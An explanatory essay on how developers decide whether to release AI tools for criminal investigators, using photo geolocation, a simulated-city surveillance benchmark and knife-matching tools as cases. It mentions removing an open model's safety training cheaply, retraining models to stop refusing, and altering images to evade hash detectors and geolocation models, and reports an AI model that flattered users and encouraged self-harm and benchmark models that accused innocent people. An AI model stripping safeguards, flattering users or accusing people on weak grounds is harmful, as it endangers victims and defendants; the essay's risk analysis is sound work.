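# Open or restricted release of AI tools built for criminal investigators: how developers weigh defensive benefit against misuse

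## What is being decided, and who can be helped or harmed

An investigator tool is an AI system built for, or sold to, people who investigate crime. Some estimate where a photograph was taken. Others match faces, search phone and bank records, or find child sexual abuse material on a seized computer. *Artificial Intelligence Application Approaches for Law Enforcement* (Bloedorn, Carlisle and colleagues, 2025) also describes more ordinary uses, such as live translation and drafting case reports. The developer of such a tool has to decide whether to publish the whole system, publish part of it, share it with police agencies whose identity it has checked, or keep it in house.

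Raven, made by the American company Graylark Technologies, is a tool of the first kind. Cox (2026), in *AI Company Lets Cops Pinpoint Specific Houses*, reported that it can now match a photo of a room to a particular home, and that the Los Angeles Police Department and the Miami-Dade Sheriff's Office have bought access. According to TechSpot's *Police are using AI to locate homes from a single interior photo* (2026), the software picks out distinctive details, such as a washing machine and dryer in one demonstration, and searches sites such as Airbnb for the same property, even where the pictures differ. It appears to work only for certain properties. Graylark's chief executive, Daniel Heinen, recommends it for trafficking cases because traffickers use short-term rentals.

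Raven, an AI tool that estimates where a photo was taken, can help or harm people depending on who uses it, and the photo itself doesn't show who is searching or why. If Raven returns an address, a detective with a picture of a trafficking victim has a lead to verify. A man looking for a woman who has left him could use the same result to find her home. 404 Media's *The Powerful AI Tool That Cops (or Stalkers) Can Use* reported that some members of the public asked for this kind of help while the tool, then named GeoSpy, was open to everyone. An officer without a case could also run a search out of curiosity, or run thousands. A speaker quoted in heise's *Graylark closes public access to AI tool for geolocation* distinguished police use on evidence in a serious crime from mass use to build a database of locations.

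Developers sometimes openly acknowledge that their tools are dual-use, meaning they can serve both protective and harmful purposes. In *Kierston & KierstonBench*, Semenov and Dorofeev (2026) describe a simulation of about 125,000 residents of Allentown, Pennsylvania, with invented phone, bank and license-plate records, and a test of how well language models investigate crimes in it. They call both dual-use because the skill they measure is finding and identifying people from records.

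### The forms of release

Most investigator tools have two main parts: the code, which trains or runs the model, and the weights, which are the learned numbers that make a trained model work. *NTIA's Balanced Approach* (Venzke, 2024) cites a 2023 US executive order that defines weights as numerical representations of the relationships a system observes during training between its inputs and its eventual output. Anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model.

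The table lists the forms a release can take, from most to least open, with the control each leaves to the developer.

| Form | What outsiders receive | What the developer can monitor | What it can change | What it can withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code and weights for all | Everything needed to run and alter the tool | Download counts at most | New versions, which users may ignore | No existing copy |
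| Code without weights | The program; users must train their own model | Download counts at most | New versions of the code | No existing copy of the code; the weights never left |
| Artifacts on request | Chosen files, such as a data set or weights, for people who apply | Who received them | Corrected files, sent to known recipients | Future requests; past ones only through a contract |
| Source code for vetted agencies | The program, running on the agency's machines | What the agency agrees to report | Updates the agency agrees to install | License and support, though the files stay behind |
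| Hosted access | Answers to queries | Every query | The whole system, for all users at once | Any account, or the service |
| Internal use only | Nothing, or finished results | All use | Everything | Everything |

The first two rows are open release, where anyone may download the code, the weights or both. With vetted access, the developer checks the identity and purpose of agencies or people before letting them use the tool. With hosted access, people use the tool over a network while the developer keeps the code and weights. Hosting and vetting are separate choices. When anyone could open a free GeoSpy account, it was a hosted service with the controls in the fifth row, but it did not vet its users.

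This list is based on the one in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023), which reviewed five years of releases and replaced the choice between open and closed with six levels: fully closed, staged, hosted, accessible through a programming interface, downloadable, and fully open. That paper covers systems that generate text and images for the general public. Tools for investigators have a narrower set of customers, so giving source code to a police agency needs its own row. Staged release is more a schedule for moving from one form of release to another than a form itself.

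Solaiman's warning about restricted downloads applies to the two middle rows. A developer can choose its recipients but cannot see whether they share a password or send the weights to a colleague. Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, began with hosted access in 2022, and the weights leaked 12 days later. Solaiman still considers the restriction a useful barrier, but a single careless recipient of an investigator tool could defeat it.

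A developer can also combine open and restricted release by withholding one component, called a carve-out, and releasing the rest of the system. Semenov and Dorofeev published their simulation code and its public inputs but withheld the records it generated, because an invented name and address might match those of a real person and link that person to a crime.

### Why a published file cannot be recalled

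A download creates a second copy on a machine the developer does not control. Deleting the original stops new downloads from that address, but existing copies remain and can be copied again. A license may forbid further use, but it can be enforced only against people the developer can find and a court can reach. The developer also loses the controls a host would have over each downloaded copy. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, list these as monitoring usage, limiting the rate of queries, detecting unusual activity, revoking access, updating safeguards, investigating abuse and shutting the model down.

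*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two releases by OpenAI. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI then restored the earlier version. It cannot withdraw gpt-oss-120b in the same way, because it published the model's weights, which are downloaded more than 3 million times a month. A developer that hosts its model can also fix a flaw for every user, while one that publishes the weights cannot guarantee that users will adopt the fix (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026).

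Limits built into a published tool also don't last long. Users can switch off a filter that sits outside the model, and they can retrain the model itself. Toh and Jain cite an experiment that undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, a large open-weight language model, for under $200 of computing. Users could probably do the same to a location model trained to refuse pictures of private homes once its weights were public.

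*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) calls open release one-directional because a developer can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. Graylark could end public access to GeoSpy because it had kept the tool on its own servers. The irreversibility of open release is a good reason to settle doubts before publishing, but a weaker reason never to publish, because delay can also do permanent harm, for instance to a child whom an underfunded unit fails to find in the meantime. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) stresses the "permanent and widely distributed access" that open weights create, but still favors tying each release to testable safety criteria over ruling out open release. According to Venzke, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration recommended in 2024 building the capacity to monitor the risks of general-purpose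 models, rather than restricting the publication of their weights at that time.

### Three kinds of harm

Repurposing is the use of an investigator tool by outsiders against victims or other private people. The clearest example is a stalker who uses Raven to find someone's address. Restricting access keeps the tool from the stalker, but this protects people only to the extent that the tool is better than the next best one available. Marginal risk is the harm a release adds to what people could already do without it. In photo geolocation, the gap between restricted and public tools is narrowing. *Not Where You Think* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested general-purpose models that anyone can use on 525 ordinary outdoor photos, excluding those with famous landmarks or visible location markers. Google's Gemini-3-Flash placed about 26% of them within a kilometer, at a cost of roughly 17 cents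 per photo. The paper did not test indoor photos, where Raven's search of property listings may still give its users an advantage that a stalker cannot easily get elsewhere.

Evasion is a change in offenders' behavior or files that makes a detector miss them. Many systems that look for known abuse images compute a perceptual hash, a short fingerprint that stays similar when the image changes slightly. They compare it with a hash list, a database of fingerprints of known illegal images. An offender who has the hashing program can alter a picture and test it in private until the fingerprint changes enough. If the detector runs only on a host's servers, the offender has to submit every attempt to the host, which can count the attempts and block further ones.

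Restricting a tool helps less when offenders can practice on a similar one. Shi and colleagues also built a method that edits small, telling details in a photo so that a model places it somewhere else. When Gemini-3-Flash planned the edits, the share of photos that GPT-5-mini placed within a kilometer of the true location fell from about 17% to 2.5%. So a person may be able to mislead a geolocation tool they have never used. Shi and colleagues meant the method to protect people from stalkers, but it would work equally well for a trafficker.

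Restricting a tool's release does little to prevent insider misuse, which is improper use by people with authorized access. The clearest evidence comes from license-plate readers, roadside cameras that log passing cars in a database. Flock, the largest US supplier, hosts its system itself, and police agencies decide which of their officers get a login. The Washington Post's *How rogue officers turned a nationwide camera network into a tool* (2026) uses police and court records to identify at least 50 officers whom authorities had charged or accused of unauthorized use of plate readers, 46 of them on Flock's system. In 26 of the cases, investigators said the officers had spied on wives, girlfriends, former partners, those partners' new companions or women they wanted to meet. A police chief in Georgia looked up his former girlfriend and her teenage daughter about 600 times.

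Flock answers that such officers are a small share of its 140,000 active users. That is true of the known cases, but agencies have made only some of their search logs public, so the real number is uncertain. The logs are the one advantage of hosting here. The woman in Georgia learned the extent of the searches from a website that collects them. If her former partner's department had run the software on its own machines, the agency he led would have held the record. Logs also help only if someone reads them. The Institute for Justice's *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (2026) describes an officer in Norfolk, Virginia, who repeatedly typed "la la la la" as the reason for a search without anyone noticing.

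Insider misuse and repurposing can also occur in the same case. The same database lists a San Jose officer who allegedly tracked a victim of domestic violence on behalf of her abuser. Vetting had kept the abuser from using the system himself, but he apparently got the information he wanted through the officer. Not all of the database's 279 incidents involve misconduct; some are camera errors or wrongful stops.

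### Who has a stake

The United States has about 18,000 law enforcement agencies (Bloedorn et al.), and their budgets differ enormously. Openly releasing a tool does little for a poorer sheriff's office that has no suitable computers and nobody to install it. *Beyond Release* (2025) distinguishes release, meaning whether a component is available, from access, which also depends on resources, usability and usefulness. A paid service can therefore reach more agencies than free code. The Post found that Flock spread to small-town departments with subscriptions of around $3,000 per camera per year. Large agencies with their own engineers gain more from source code, which they can inspect and adapt.

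Wider release can help some victims and harm others. A trafficked teenager benefits if more police units have a tool like Raven, but giving more people access also increases the risk that someone will use it to find a woman in hiding. Neither is likely to take part in the developer's decision.

Suspects and defendants can be harmed when a tool confidently gives a wrong answer. Semenov and Dorofeev tested sixteen language models on their simulated city, and none identified the perpetrator in any of the five tasks that asked for a suspect. Some declined to answer, and others named people whom the records did not connect to the crime. In several runs, they did so after treating gun ownership or a criminal record as grounds for suspicion. Bloedorn and colleagues note that police methods have to satisfy a court and a jury, and that an officer cannot justify a result just by saying it came from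 an AI. To challenge such a result, a defense lawyer needs some way to examine the tool, which a closed release may not allow.

Much of the data these tools use comes from bystanders. Flock's cameras record 20 billion plate scans a month, presumably nearly all of them of people who aren't suspected of anything, and Raven's matches rely on photos that owners posted to rent out their homes. Errors also affect bystanders. The Institute for Justice describes a couple in Lexington, Kentucky, who found police at their home at night with guns drawn after a camera misidentified their truck.

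Outside researchers want enough access to check developers' claims. They can learn a good deal from queries alone. For example, in *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models*, Grainge, Waheed and colleagues (2025) tested 25 models and measured 61% accuracy on images resembling social media posts. Tse and colleagues point out that other work, such as tracing how a model reaches its answer, can require access to the weights.

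Foreign governments can download whatever is public. One task in Semenov and Dorofeev's benchmark is to identify the members of a protest. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra refused it before looking at any records, citing the sensitivity of political participation, but a government with a model's weights could try to train it not to refuse such tasks. Semenov and Dorofeev doubt that secrecy would stop a determined state. Neither is an expert in telecommunications or US law, yet they built their system in about three and a half months with the help of AI, and they expect governments to be able to build larger ones. Open release could also help police in poorer countries, who could adapt a tool to their own language and run it without sending evidence abroad. Tse and colleagues credit both benefits to open weights in general.

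## Which parts to publish and which to hold back

A developer can decide separately whether to release each part of a tool. Besides its code and weights, an investigator tool may have training data, from which the model learned, and reference data, such as a gallery of faces or a hash list, with which the finished tool compares each new case. Tools that use a language model also have prompts, the written instructions the model receives. These often spell out an investigative procedure, such as which records to check first and what counts as enough evidence. Other parts can include a threshold (the score above which the tool reports a match), generated outputs (records or reports the tool has produced), and the evaluation tasks the developer used to test it.

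For each part, the developer should ask who would gain from having it, whether a competent reader could rebuild it from the published paper, and whether it exposes real people or methods that investigators still use. Offenders and stalkers may gain as well as police. The developer should normally publish a part if honest users gain most and it exposes nobody. If it exposes someone, the developer should hold it back, though this protects people only if outsiders can't easily rebuild it.

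KnifeHunter, which UK police use to match a photo of a knife to a catalogue of 543 types, shows how the decision to publish or hold back can differ between parts of one tool. *From Weapons to Events* (Mustafa and Husain, 2026) describes the design and training settings of its network in enough detail for a reader to rebuild it. The reader could also collect shop photos like those that supplied 171 of the types. The photos for the other 372 would be hard for an outsider to replace, because 332 of those types were photographed in a police evidence store and 40 come from knives that the UK Border Force seized.

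The developer then has to ask again whether someone could rebuild a sensitive part, this time from the release as a whole, because two harmless parts can produce a sensitive one when combined. Kierston, the simulation of Allentown, has this problem.

### How Kierston and its benchmark work

Semenov and Dorofeev built an engine, Kierston, and KierstonBench, a test that uses the engine's records. The engine first builds a city from public data in 31 steps. It takes households from census survey samples, buildings and roads from OpenStreetMap, and the taller radio masts from a federal register. It then simulates each resident's day and derives all the records from it. A resident who drives to a supermarket may leave a plate read, several phone connections and a card payment, all with consistent times and places. The engine also keeps the true account of the day, so Semenov and Dorofeev can check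 whether a model's conclusion is right, which police can rarely do with real records.

Their rule was to invent anything that identifies a person and to use real details for anything a model might look up, such as a mast, a road or a phone model.

The model under test requests records from fifteen sources, including phone carriers, banks, courts and the operator of 74 plate-reading cameras. The sources don't use a shared number to identify each person. To get from a license plate to a phone, for example, the model can find the car's registered owner and then search the carriers' subscriber lists for that name.

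The benchmark has 32 families of tasks. In 22 of them, the model answers a narrow question about an ordinary day, such as where someone lives or who was in a car. Seven involve an event that has just happened or is still going on. In five of these, the model has to name a suspect in a bar shooting, a street shooting, an explosion, a school shooting or an abduction, using records that stop 8 to 25 minutes after the crime. In the last three families, the model has to check a 911 caller's false story against the records.

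Scores run from −1 to 1. A correct Social Security number earns 1, a correct name and date of birth usually 0.6, and a name alone 0.3. A wrong identification costs the same amounts, and declining to answer scores 0. For a ranked list of suspects, the formula is:

score = (credit for the best correct entry ÷ its rank) − (sum of each wrong entry's credit ÷ its rank, up to a maximum of 1)

A model that lists two Social Security numbers, an innocent person's first and the culprit's second, scores 1/2 − 1 = −0.5.

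Each of the sixteen models attempted one task from each family once, with 20 minutes to investigate. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol had the highest average score, 0.55, and GPT-6 Luna had the lowest, 0.15. No model solved any of the five suspect tasks. In 53 of the 80 runs on those tasks, the model named only the wrong people, and in the other 27 it gave no answer.

Models did much better at finding people than at solving crimes. All sixteen identified the owner of a messaging account and the other party to a phone call. Fifteen traced a hoax emergency call to the man who made it, and nine worked out where a particular person lived.

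The failures on the suspect tasks are weak evidence that such a system is safe to release. Semenov and Dorofeev expect them to recur in a larger test, but five examples are too few to show how often a model would succeed. The benchmark also deliberately includes some cases that cannot be resolved from the records. Some of the errors look fixable. In the street shooting, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 considered only phones that contacted the network during the shots, but the shooter's phone had disconnected a minute earlier. A prompt that warned against this filter might have kept the phone on the list.

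### The case for publishing the code

Semenov and Dorofeev published the code for both the benchmark and the engine. They argue that withholding it would not meaningfully stop anyone, because their paper is "essentially a guide for building such software". This is largely true. The paper gives the spacing of cell sites for each building density, the probability that a camera misreads a plate at twilight, the rules for placing the cameras, and the name of every column in every table a model can query. A good programmer with a capable AI model could work from these details.

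The developers show that releasing the code adds little once the paper is public, but they also wrote the paper, and their argument doesn't settle whether it should have included so much detail. A developer who wanted to keep a system like this from spreading would have to leave details out of the paper too, which would make its results harder to check. It makes sense to review the paper first, since its contents affect whether holding back the other parts is worthwhile.

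Two non-experts developed the code in at most three and a half months, so as a rough estimate, downloading it saves up to seven person-months of work. The real saving is probably smaller, because someone rebuilding the code could use the paper as a guide, and the original figure includes time spent running the benchmark. The saving would matter little to a government. But without the free code, a small company that sells data analysis to police might not start the project, nor might an academic who wants to measure how often a misread plate leads police to the wrong car.

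A stalker gains almost nothing from the code, because it contains no real person's phone or bank records and he cannot query a phone carrier. An organization that already holds such records gains more, because it could use the simulated city to find out which model and prompt track people best. It could also plan where to put cameras. For roads inside the city, Kierston's method repeatedly picks the road used by the most drivers not yet covered by a camera. Semenov and Dorofeev themselves list planning plate-reader networks among the engine's uses. But most organizations with access to such data could afford to build their own simulator, so publishing the code looks like the right decision.

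### Whether the carve-out protects anyone

Semenov and Dorofeev held back both the evaluation tasks and the generated records to avoid matches with real people. Some matches are almost certain, because there are so many invented residents, their names suit their age and ethnicity, and their homes are real buildings. The records would damage anyone they seemed to describe, because they include arrests, bankruptcies, immigration status and prescriptions. Semenov and Dorofeev also removed the obvious signs of a test, since models may behave differently when they detect one. As a result, a stray table from Kierston could be mistaken for a leak from a police database.

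Yet readers can generate the records themselves. The engine and its inputs are public, and building the city requires only Python and one free numerical package. A fixed starting number, called a seed, determines all the random choices, so anyone who runs the same version with the same seed gets the same residents and names. The scripts that stage the crimes also use seeds. Keeping the seeds secret would help only if they were too long to guess. Even then, a reader could choose a different seed and get a city full of plausible names, some of them belonging to real people.

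So the carve-out does little to stop someone who wants the records, but it helps prevent accidents. If the files were on a public website, an employer searching for an applicant's name might find an arrest record and not realize it was fictional, whereas someone who had just generated the records would know. The carve-out also means that Semenov and Dorofeev have not themselves published a false accusation against anyone, which would probably matter if a real person with a matching name sued them. These benefits are modest, but so is the inconvenience to honest researchers, who can also generate their own data. Semenov and Dorofeev give only privacy and defamation as their reasons, and do not claim that the carve-out limits surveillance.

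Other benchmark developers often keep tasks private so that nobody can train a model on the answers. Kierston's carve-out is weak protection against that too, but testers can use the public code to create new tasks from an unused seed.

A developer who plans to withhold part of a tool should first try to rebuild that part from the released ones. If that takes only an afternoon, the developer may need to change what the released parts can produce. For instance, a public version of Kierston could give its residents names that no real person is likely to have. Models would then be more likely to recognize the test, which would make the results less accurate.

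### Labels without footage

Holding back part of a release works better when nobody can recreate that part. Mustafa and Husain also built UKBWV-27, a test of how well AI systems describe video from police body cameras. It uses 27 public recordings, totalling 118 minutes, of incidents involving 16 UK police forces. News outlets published 24 of them and police forces published three. The people shown in the recordings include minors, injured people and a man who died after officers restrained him.

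The release consists of links to the source videos, labels for 53 events, transcripts that give each speaker's role, and notes on which segments to use. Mustafa and Husain had not yet posted these files when the paper appeared. They do not redistribute footage, reasoning that public availability is not consent. If a publisher takes a video down, they will remove it from the next version of the benchmark and recompute the results. People who appear in the videos can ask them to correct or delete annotations.

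Nobody can reconstruct a video from its labels, so the original publisher keeps whatever control it had. But the test will shrink as links stop working, and two teams that use it a year apart may test on different material. The three longest recordings make up more than a third of the footage, so losing one of them could change the results noticeably.

The released parts still expose people to some extent. A transcript records what someone said, perhaps during the worst moments of their life, and downloaded copies will remain even if the video is taken down. Mustafa and Husain don't name anyone, but they list the police force, type of incident, publisher and upload year for each recording, which is probably enough to find many of the incidents with a search engine.

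Researchers can sometimes alter data instead of withholding it. *Query-Composition Sensitivity of Open-Vocabulary Detectors in Under-Canopy Search and Rescue* (2026), a study of software for search and rescue in forests, blurs the faces in its images and shares them under a non-commercial license, but keeps any trained model private. It also prohibits surveillance uses. Someone could ignore that prohibition, but the faces would still be blurred. Blurring would be less effective for body-camera recordings, where voices and circumstances can also identify people.

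### Prompts that describe live methods

Semenov and Dorofeev print the general instructions that every model received, along with a few sample cases. Mustafa and Husain also print their prompts, one of them abridged. Both pairs can do this safely because the prompts were written for tests, and Kierston's instructions describe a records system that does not exist. A working unit's prompts are more sensitive.

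*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Al Faisal and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI assistant for a university's security operations center, the office that monitors its computer network for break-ins. Two of the researchers worked there as analysts during the study, which lasted about 14 months. The assistant takes an alert, searches the center's logs and outside services, and drafts a report for a human analyst, who makes the decision. A police unit with a similar assistant would face the same question of which parts to publish.

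The developers released only their codebook, the list of categories they used to classify what analysts did with the assistant's drafts in 108 cases. A non-disclosure agreement and research ethics rules prevented them from sharing the case data. They also withheld the source code and prompts, which together show which sources the center consults for each type of alert, what evidence it considers sufficient, and when its analysts abandon a line of inquiry. An intruder with this information could work out what the center fails to check.

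Banstola and colleagues considered removing the sensitive details and concluded that the remaining system would no longer resemble the one they had tested. Their results support this. The median similarity between the assistant's draft and the analyst's final report was 98% in the 55 cases where analysts used their own prompts, compared with 70% in the 38 cases that used the original prompt. Analysts chose their own cases and prompts, so other differences may explain part of the gap. Still, much of the tool's value seems to have been in the prompts, so someone trying to reproduce the study without them would be testing a different system.

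This is a weaker reason for publishing no code at all. The assistant's core is a standard loop in which a language model determines what information it needs, calls a tool, and processes the result. Banstola and colleagues describe that loop in the paper and built it with public software. Releasing a version with invented log sources and a sample prompt would not let others reproduce their findings, but other security teams could build on it, and an intruder would learn nothing about this center from it. The non-disclosure agreement may have prohibited even that release.

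The paper discloses a little of the information that withholding the prompts protects. To explain why the assistant and the analysts sometimes disagreed, Banstola and colleagues describe a common type of alert that analysts often closed as harmless, and give the analysts' reason. The detail is minor, but a developer who checks only the code and data for sensitive material can easily miss such details in the paper's text.

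### Weights and thresholds

Kierston follows programmed rules, and the security assistant uses existing open models, so neither project had weights of its own to release. Developers who do have weights often publish the code and keep the weights private, as PIGEON's developers did with their photo-location model. *Coreset-Induced Conditional Velocity Flow Matching* (2026), a paper on image generators, justifies this with the common argument that the code alone carries little risk because rebuilding a competitive model takes multiple days on one graphics processor for each data set. That is a fairly low barrier, since someone could rent several processors and finish quickly at a price that most companies and many individuals can afford.

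Withholding the weights is much more effective when the training data is hard to obtain. A detector of child sexual abuse material, for example, learns from images that most people cannot legally possess, so an outsider with only the code could not train it properly. A developer who withholds the data but publishes the weights still gives away much of what the model learned from that data.

Thresholds are easy to overlook because each is a single number. In Kierston, correct plate reads have a confidence of around 0.95 and reads with one wrong character around 0.82, but the two ranges overlap. If police acted only on reads above 0.9, they would still stop some of the wrong cars, and a driver's lawyer would want to know the cutoff. Offenders would also benefit from knowing the cutoff for a detector of illegal files, because they could alter a file until it scored just below that number.

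The table lists a default for each component, based on these cases. A developer should depart from a default when the answers to the questions about benefit, rebuilding and exposure support a different choice for a particular tool.

| Component | Usual treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Publish, after removing details of a working unit's systems | It saves honest users months of work, and a well-funded misuser could write it anyway |
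| Weights | Hold back or limit to vetted users if the tool can find real people | They supply what the model learned, and the developer cannot recall them |
| Training data | Publish if it is already public and exposes nobody new; otherwise hold back | It may show victims or evidence, and is often the hardest part to rebuild |
| Reference data | Hold back or share with vetted agencies | Face galleries expose people, and hash lists could help offenders check their files |
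| Prompts and procedure | Publish if written for a test; hold back if a working unit uses them | Live procedures reveal what investigators do not check |
| Thresholds | Publish for tools that single out people; hold back for detectors of illegal files | Defendants need them to challenge a match, but offenders could aim just below them |
| Generated outputs | Hold back if they could match real people | A reader may mistake an invented record for a real one, though this protection is weak if anyone can regenerate the files |
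| Evaluation tasks | Publish the code that creates them, or labels with links to the sources; hold back items that could identify people | Others can check the results without the developer distributing more copies of sensitive material |

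## Estimating how much a release would add to misuse

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) gives six steps for estimating marginal risk, the harm that a release would add. The steps are meant for general-purpose models with downloadable weights, but they also work for an investigator tool.

The developer first identifies who would misuse the tool, how, and with what resources. It then assesses the harm that already happens without the tool and the existing defenses, such as laws or spam filters. Next, it looks for evidence that the release would add to the harm, and judges how easily people could defend themselves against any added harm. Finally, it states the assumptions behind the estimate and how uncertain they are.

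Kapoor and colleagues reached opposite conclusions in two examples. They judged that the open models of early 2024 added little to the automated search for software flaws, because attackers had long had tools for this and defenders could use the same ones. They judged the added risk considerable for sexualized images of real people made without their consent, even though Photoshop had made such images possible for years and one Telegram bot had produced more than 100,000 of them. Users could tune an open image model to depict a particular person and pass it on to people with no skill, who could run it on a laptop. Photo geolocation resembles the second case, since a stalker usually has a particular woman in mind and often lacks only the skill to find her.

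The estimate of added misuse also depends on the baseline. A developer choosing between publishing the weights and hosting the tool should compare misuse under those two options, including misuse by people who would get past the host's checks. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that a closed release is safe. They also reviewed seven studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six, so those six could not show on their own that open models had added any harm.

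The table adapts the steps to an investigator tool, with photo geolocation as the example.

| Step | Question for the developer | Photo geolocation |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Who would misuse the tool, against whom, and with what skill and money? | A man with no training and a few photos of a woman who has moved away |
| Existing risk | How often does he succeed today, and how long does it take? | Web search, image search, help from strangers online, general-purpose AI models |
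| Existing defenses | What stops or catches him now? | Stalking laws, refusals by hosted models, removal of coordinates from photo files |
| Added risk | How much more often, or how much faster, would he succeed with the tool? | The difference between people who have the tool and people who don't |
| Ease of defense | Could victims or platforms counter the tool after its release? | Editing photos before posting them, which does nothing for photos already online |
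| Assumptions | Which guesses would change the answer? | How fast general-purpose models improve, and how many people would try |

### How to compare people with and without the tool

Measuring the added risk requires an experiment. The developer could recruit people with no training and randomly divide them into two groups. Both would get web search and the best free AI models, and one would also get the tool. Without the free models, the experiment would overstate the risk the tool adds. Participants would try to find the addresses shown in photos supplied by volunteers who agreed to have those places found. The developer would record how often each group found the right address, how long it took, and how often it was confident in a wrong one, since a wrong address could lead a violent person to a stranger's home. If the developer could host the tool, a third group could use the hosted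 version with its safeguards on.

Such a trial needs many attempts if the tool makes only a modest difference. If 20% of attempts succeed without the tool and 25% with it, the developer would need about 1,100 attempts per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, by the standard formula for comparing two proportions. Each person can try several photos, but the total would then have to be somewhat higher because one person's attempts tend to have similar results. Detecting a jump from 6% to 18% would take only about 110 attempts per group.

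### PIGEON

*PIGEON* (Haas, Skreta and colleagues, 2023) describes a model trained on pictures from 100,000 locations in GeoGuessr, an online game in which players guess where a Google Street View scene is. PIGEON first picks the most likely regions of the map, then compares the scene with its training pictures from those regions. On 5,000 new locations, it named the right country 92% of the time. Its guess was within 25 km of the true location 40.4% of the time and within 1 km 5.4% of the time. It also won all six games against one of the world's best players.

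PIGEON needs four pictures that together show the whole surroundings, which a stalker would rarely have. A second model, PIGEOTTO, works from a single ordinary photo. On Im2GPS3k, a standard test set of about 3,000 photos from Flickr, PIGEOTTO placed 36.7% within 25 km of where they were taken and 11.3% within 1 km.

Haas and colleagues published their code "for academic validation" and withheld the weights of both models, citing dual-use risks. They noted that neither model could reliably identify a street and warned that the danger would grow as such systems became more precise. They did not estimate what a stalker could already do without the models.

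A rough estimate is still possible. PIGEON can only output a place from its training set, and the 100,000 places in that set include very few people's homes. Even a guess that is right to within 1 km leaves about three square kilometers to search, which in a city can hold thousands of homes. Releasing the weights in 2023 would therefore have given almost no help to someone looking for a person's address, though it might have helped them learn which city the person had moved to. A better reason to withhold the weights was that someone could have trained them further on closely spaced photographs of a single city.

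### GeoSpy

GeoSpy, which Graylark now sells to police as Raven, began as a side project. According to Silverman (2025), in *AI-enabled geolocation*, Daniel Heinen built it with his twin brothers while working as an AI research engineer at a defense company, and posted a link on Reddit in about 2023. The public could use it until January 2025. 404 Media's *The Powerful AI Tool That Cops (or Stalkers) Can Use to Geolocate* reported that Heinen had pushed back aggressively when users asked for help finding specific women, but he closed public access only after 404 Media contacted him for comment.

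Police were interested in GeoSpy before it was closed to the public. 404 Media's *LAPD Eyes ‘GeoSpy’, an AI Tool That Can Geolocate Photos in Seconds* quotes an October 2024 email in which an official in the Los Angeles department's Robbery-Homicide division asked for a single license. 404 Media's *Cops Are Buying ‘GeoSpy’, an AI That Geolocates Photos in Seconds* cites later emails confirming purchases by Los Angeles and Miami-Dade, the first by named police agencies. Miami-Dade's Cyber Crimes Bureau was piloting the tool to develop leads. Closing the tool to the public therefore also suited a business that had begun to find paying customers, and it is hard to say how much the fear of misuse contributed.

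The requests are good evidence of a threat, because they show that people wanted to use GeoSpy against particular women. But they are weak evidence that the tool added to the risk, since nobody has published a count of how many of these users found the person they were looking for, or how many would have managed without it. 404 Media notes that professionals can do the same work, though the skill can take years to build. If so, GeoSpy helped people with a motive but no training the most.

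Graylark hosted the tool, so it was best placed to investigate misuse. It could have looked, for example, for accounts that uploaded many photos of one woman or kept submitting pictures of homes. Even a careful review would not have shown what those users did after a search or where they went once the tool closed.

### What general-purpose models can do

Many people who would misuse a new tool could already do the same thing with an existing one. GIJN's *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation* describes 500 tests run in June 2025 by Bellingcat, a group known for investigating with public sources. OpenAI's o4-mini-high did best, but Google Lens, a free image search tool, beat most of the other AI models. A developer who compared a new tool only with AI models would therefore have set the baseline too low.

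Luo, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Doxing via the Lens*, came closest to the trial described above. They took 500 photos in six parts of California, posing for the sensitive ones themselves to protect strangers' privacy. They counted how often a guess fell within 1,850 feet (564 meters) of the right spot, the distance California's privacy law uses to define sensitive location data. A group of 268 crowd workers, who could search the web but had less than six months' experience, located 6.0% of the photos this precisely. OpenAI's GPT-5 located 17.4% and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 19.7%. The models did worse on photos taken at a home than on photos of a person in public, and worse still on photos showing a person at home.

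Luo and colleagues compared people without AI to AI without people. A stalker would combine the two, checking the model's guesses against what he knows about the woman. He would also spend far longer on one photo than a crowd worker does. Their results probably understate what a determined person could do with either method, and can't be used to estimate what a specialized tool would add to a general one.

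Im2GPS3k allows a more direct comparison, because researchers have tested both kinds of model on it. In 2025, Grainge and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 placed 19.1% of the photos within 1 km of their true location, well above PIGEOTTO's 11.3%. The best downloadable model they tested placed 8.7%. By April 2026, downloadable models had caught up at the scale of a city. *Skill-Conditioned Visual Geolocation for Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports 36.4% within 25 km for Qwen-3-VL-30B, compared with 37.8% for GPT-5.2 and 36.7% for PIGEOTTO. Newer specialized systems are only slightly ahead. *SpotAgent* (2026) reached 40.4% within 25 km and 14.1% within 1 km.

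Anyone can now download a general-purpose model that identifies the right city about as often as the model Haas and colleagues withheld. This comparison may overstate the newer models' accuracy, because the Flickr test photos have been public for years and the models may have been trained on some of them.

How people use a model matters as much as which one they choose. In the April 2026 test, Gemini-3.0-Flash placed only 20.7% of the photos within 25 km. Shi and colleagues got 58.5% from Gemini-3-Flash on their own landmark-free photos. The two studies differed in their photos, instructions and use of web search. With GPT-5-mini, Shi and colleagues placed 7.6% of the photos within 1 km by simply asking, 11.0% by adding web search and 17.0% with their own structured prompts. A low score in one study is therefore poor evidence that the public can't do better.

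Comparisons between models and people depend just as much on which people are chosen. In *GeoAgent* (2026), which let models move through street-level scenes before answering, Gemini 3.0 Flash had a median error of 5 km, compared with 996 km for the human reference. Yet no model in *GeoGuesser Bench* (2026), which included GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, reached the human baseline on the competition set. A stalker is more likely to resemble an untrained player than an expert, unless he can persuade an expert to help him.

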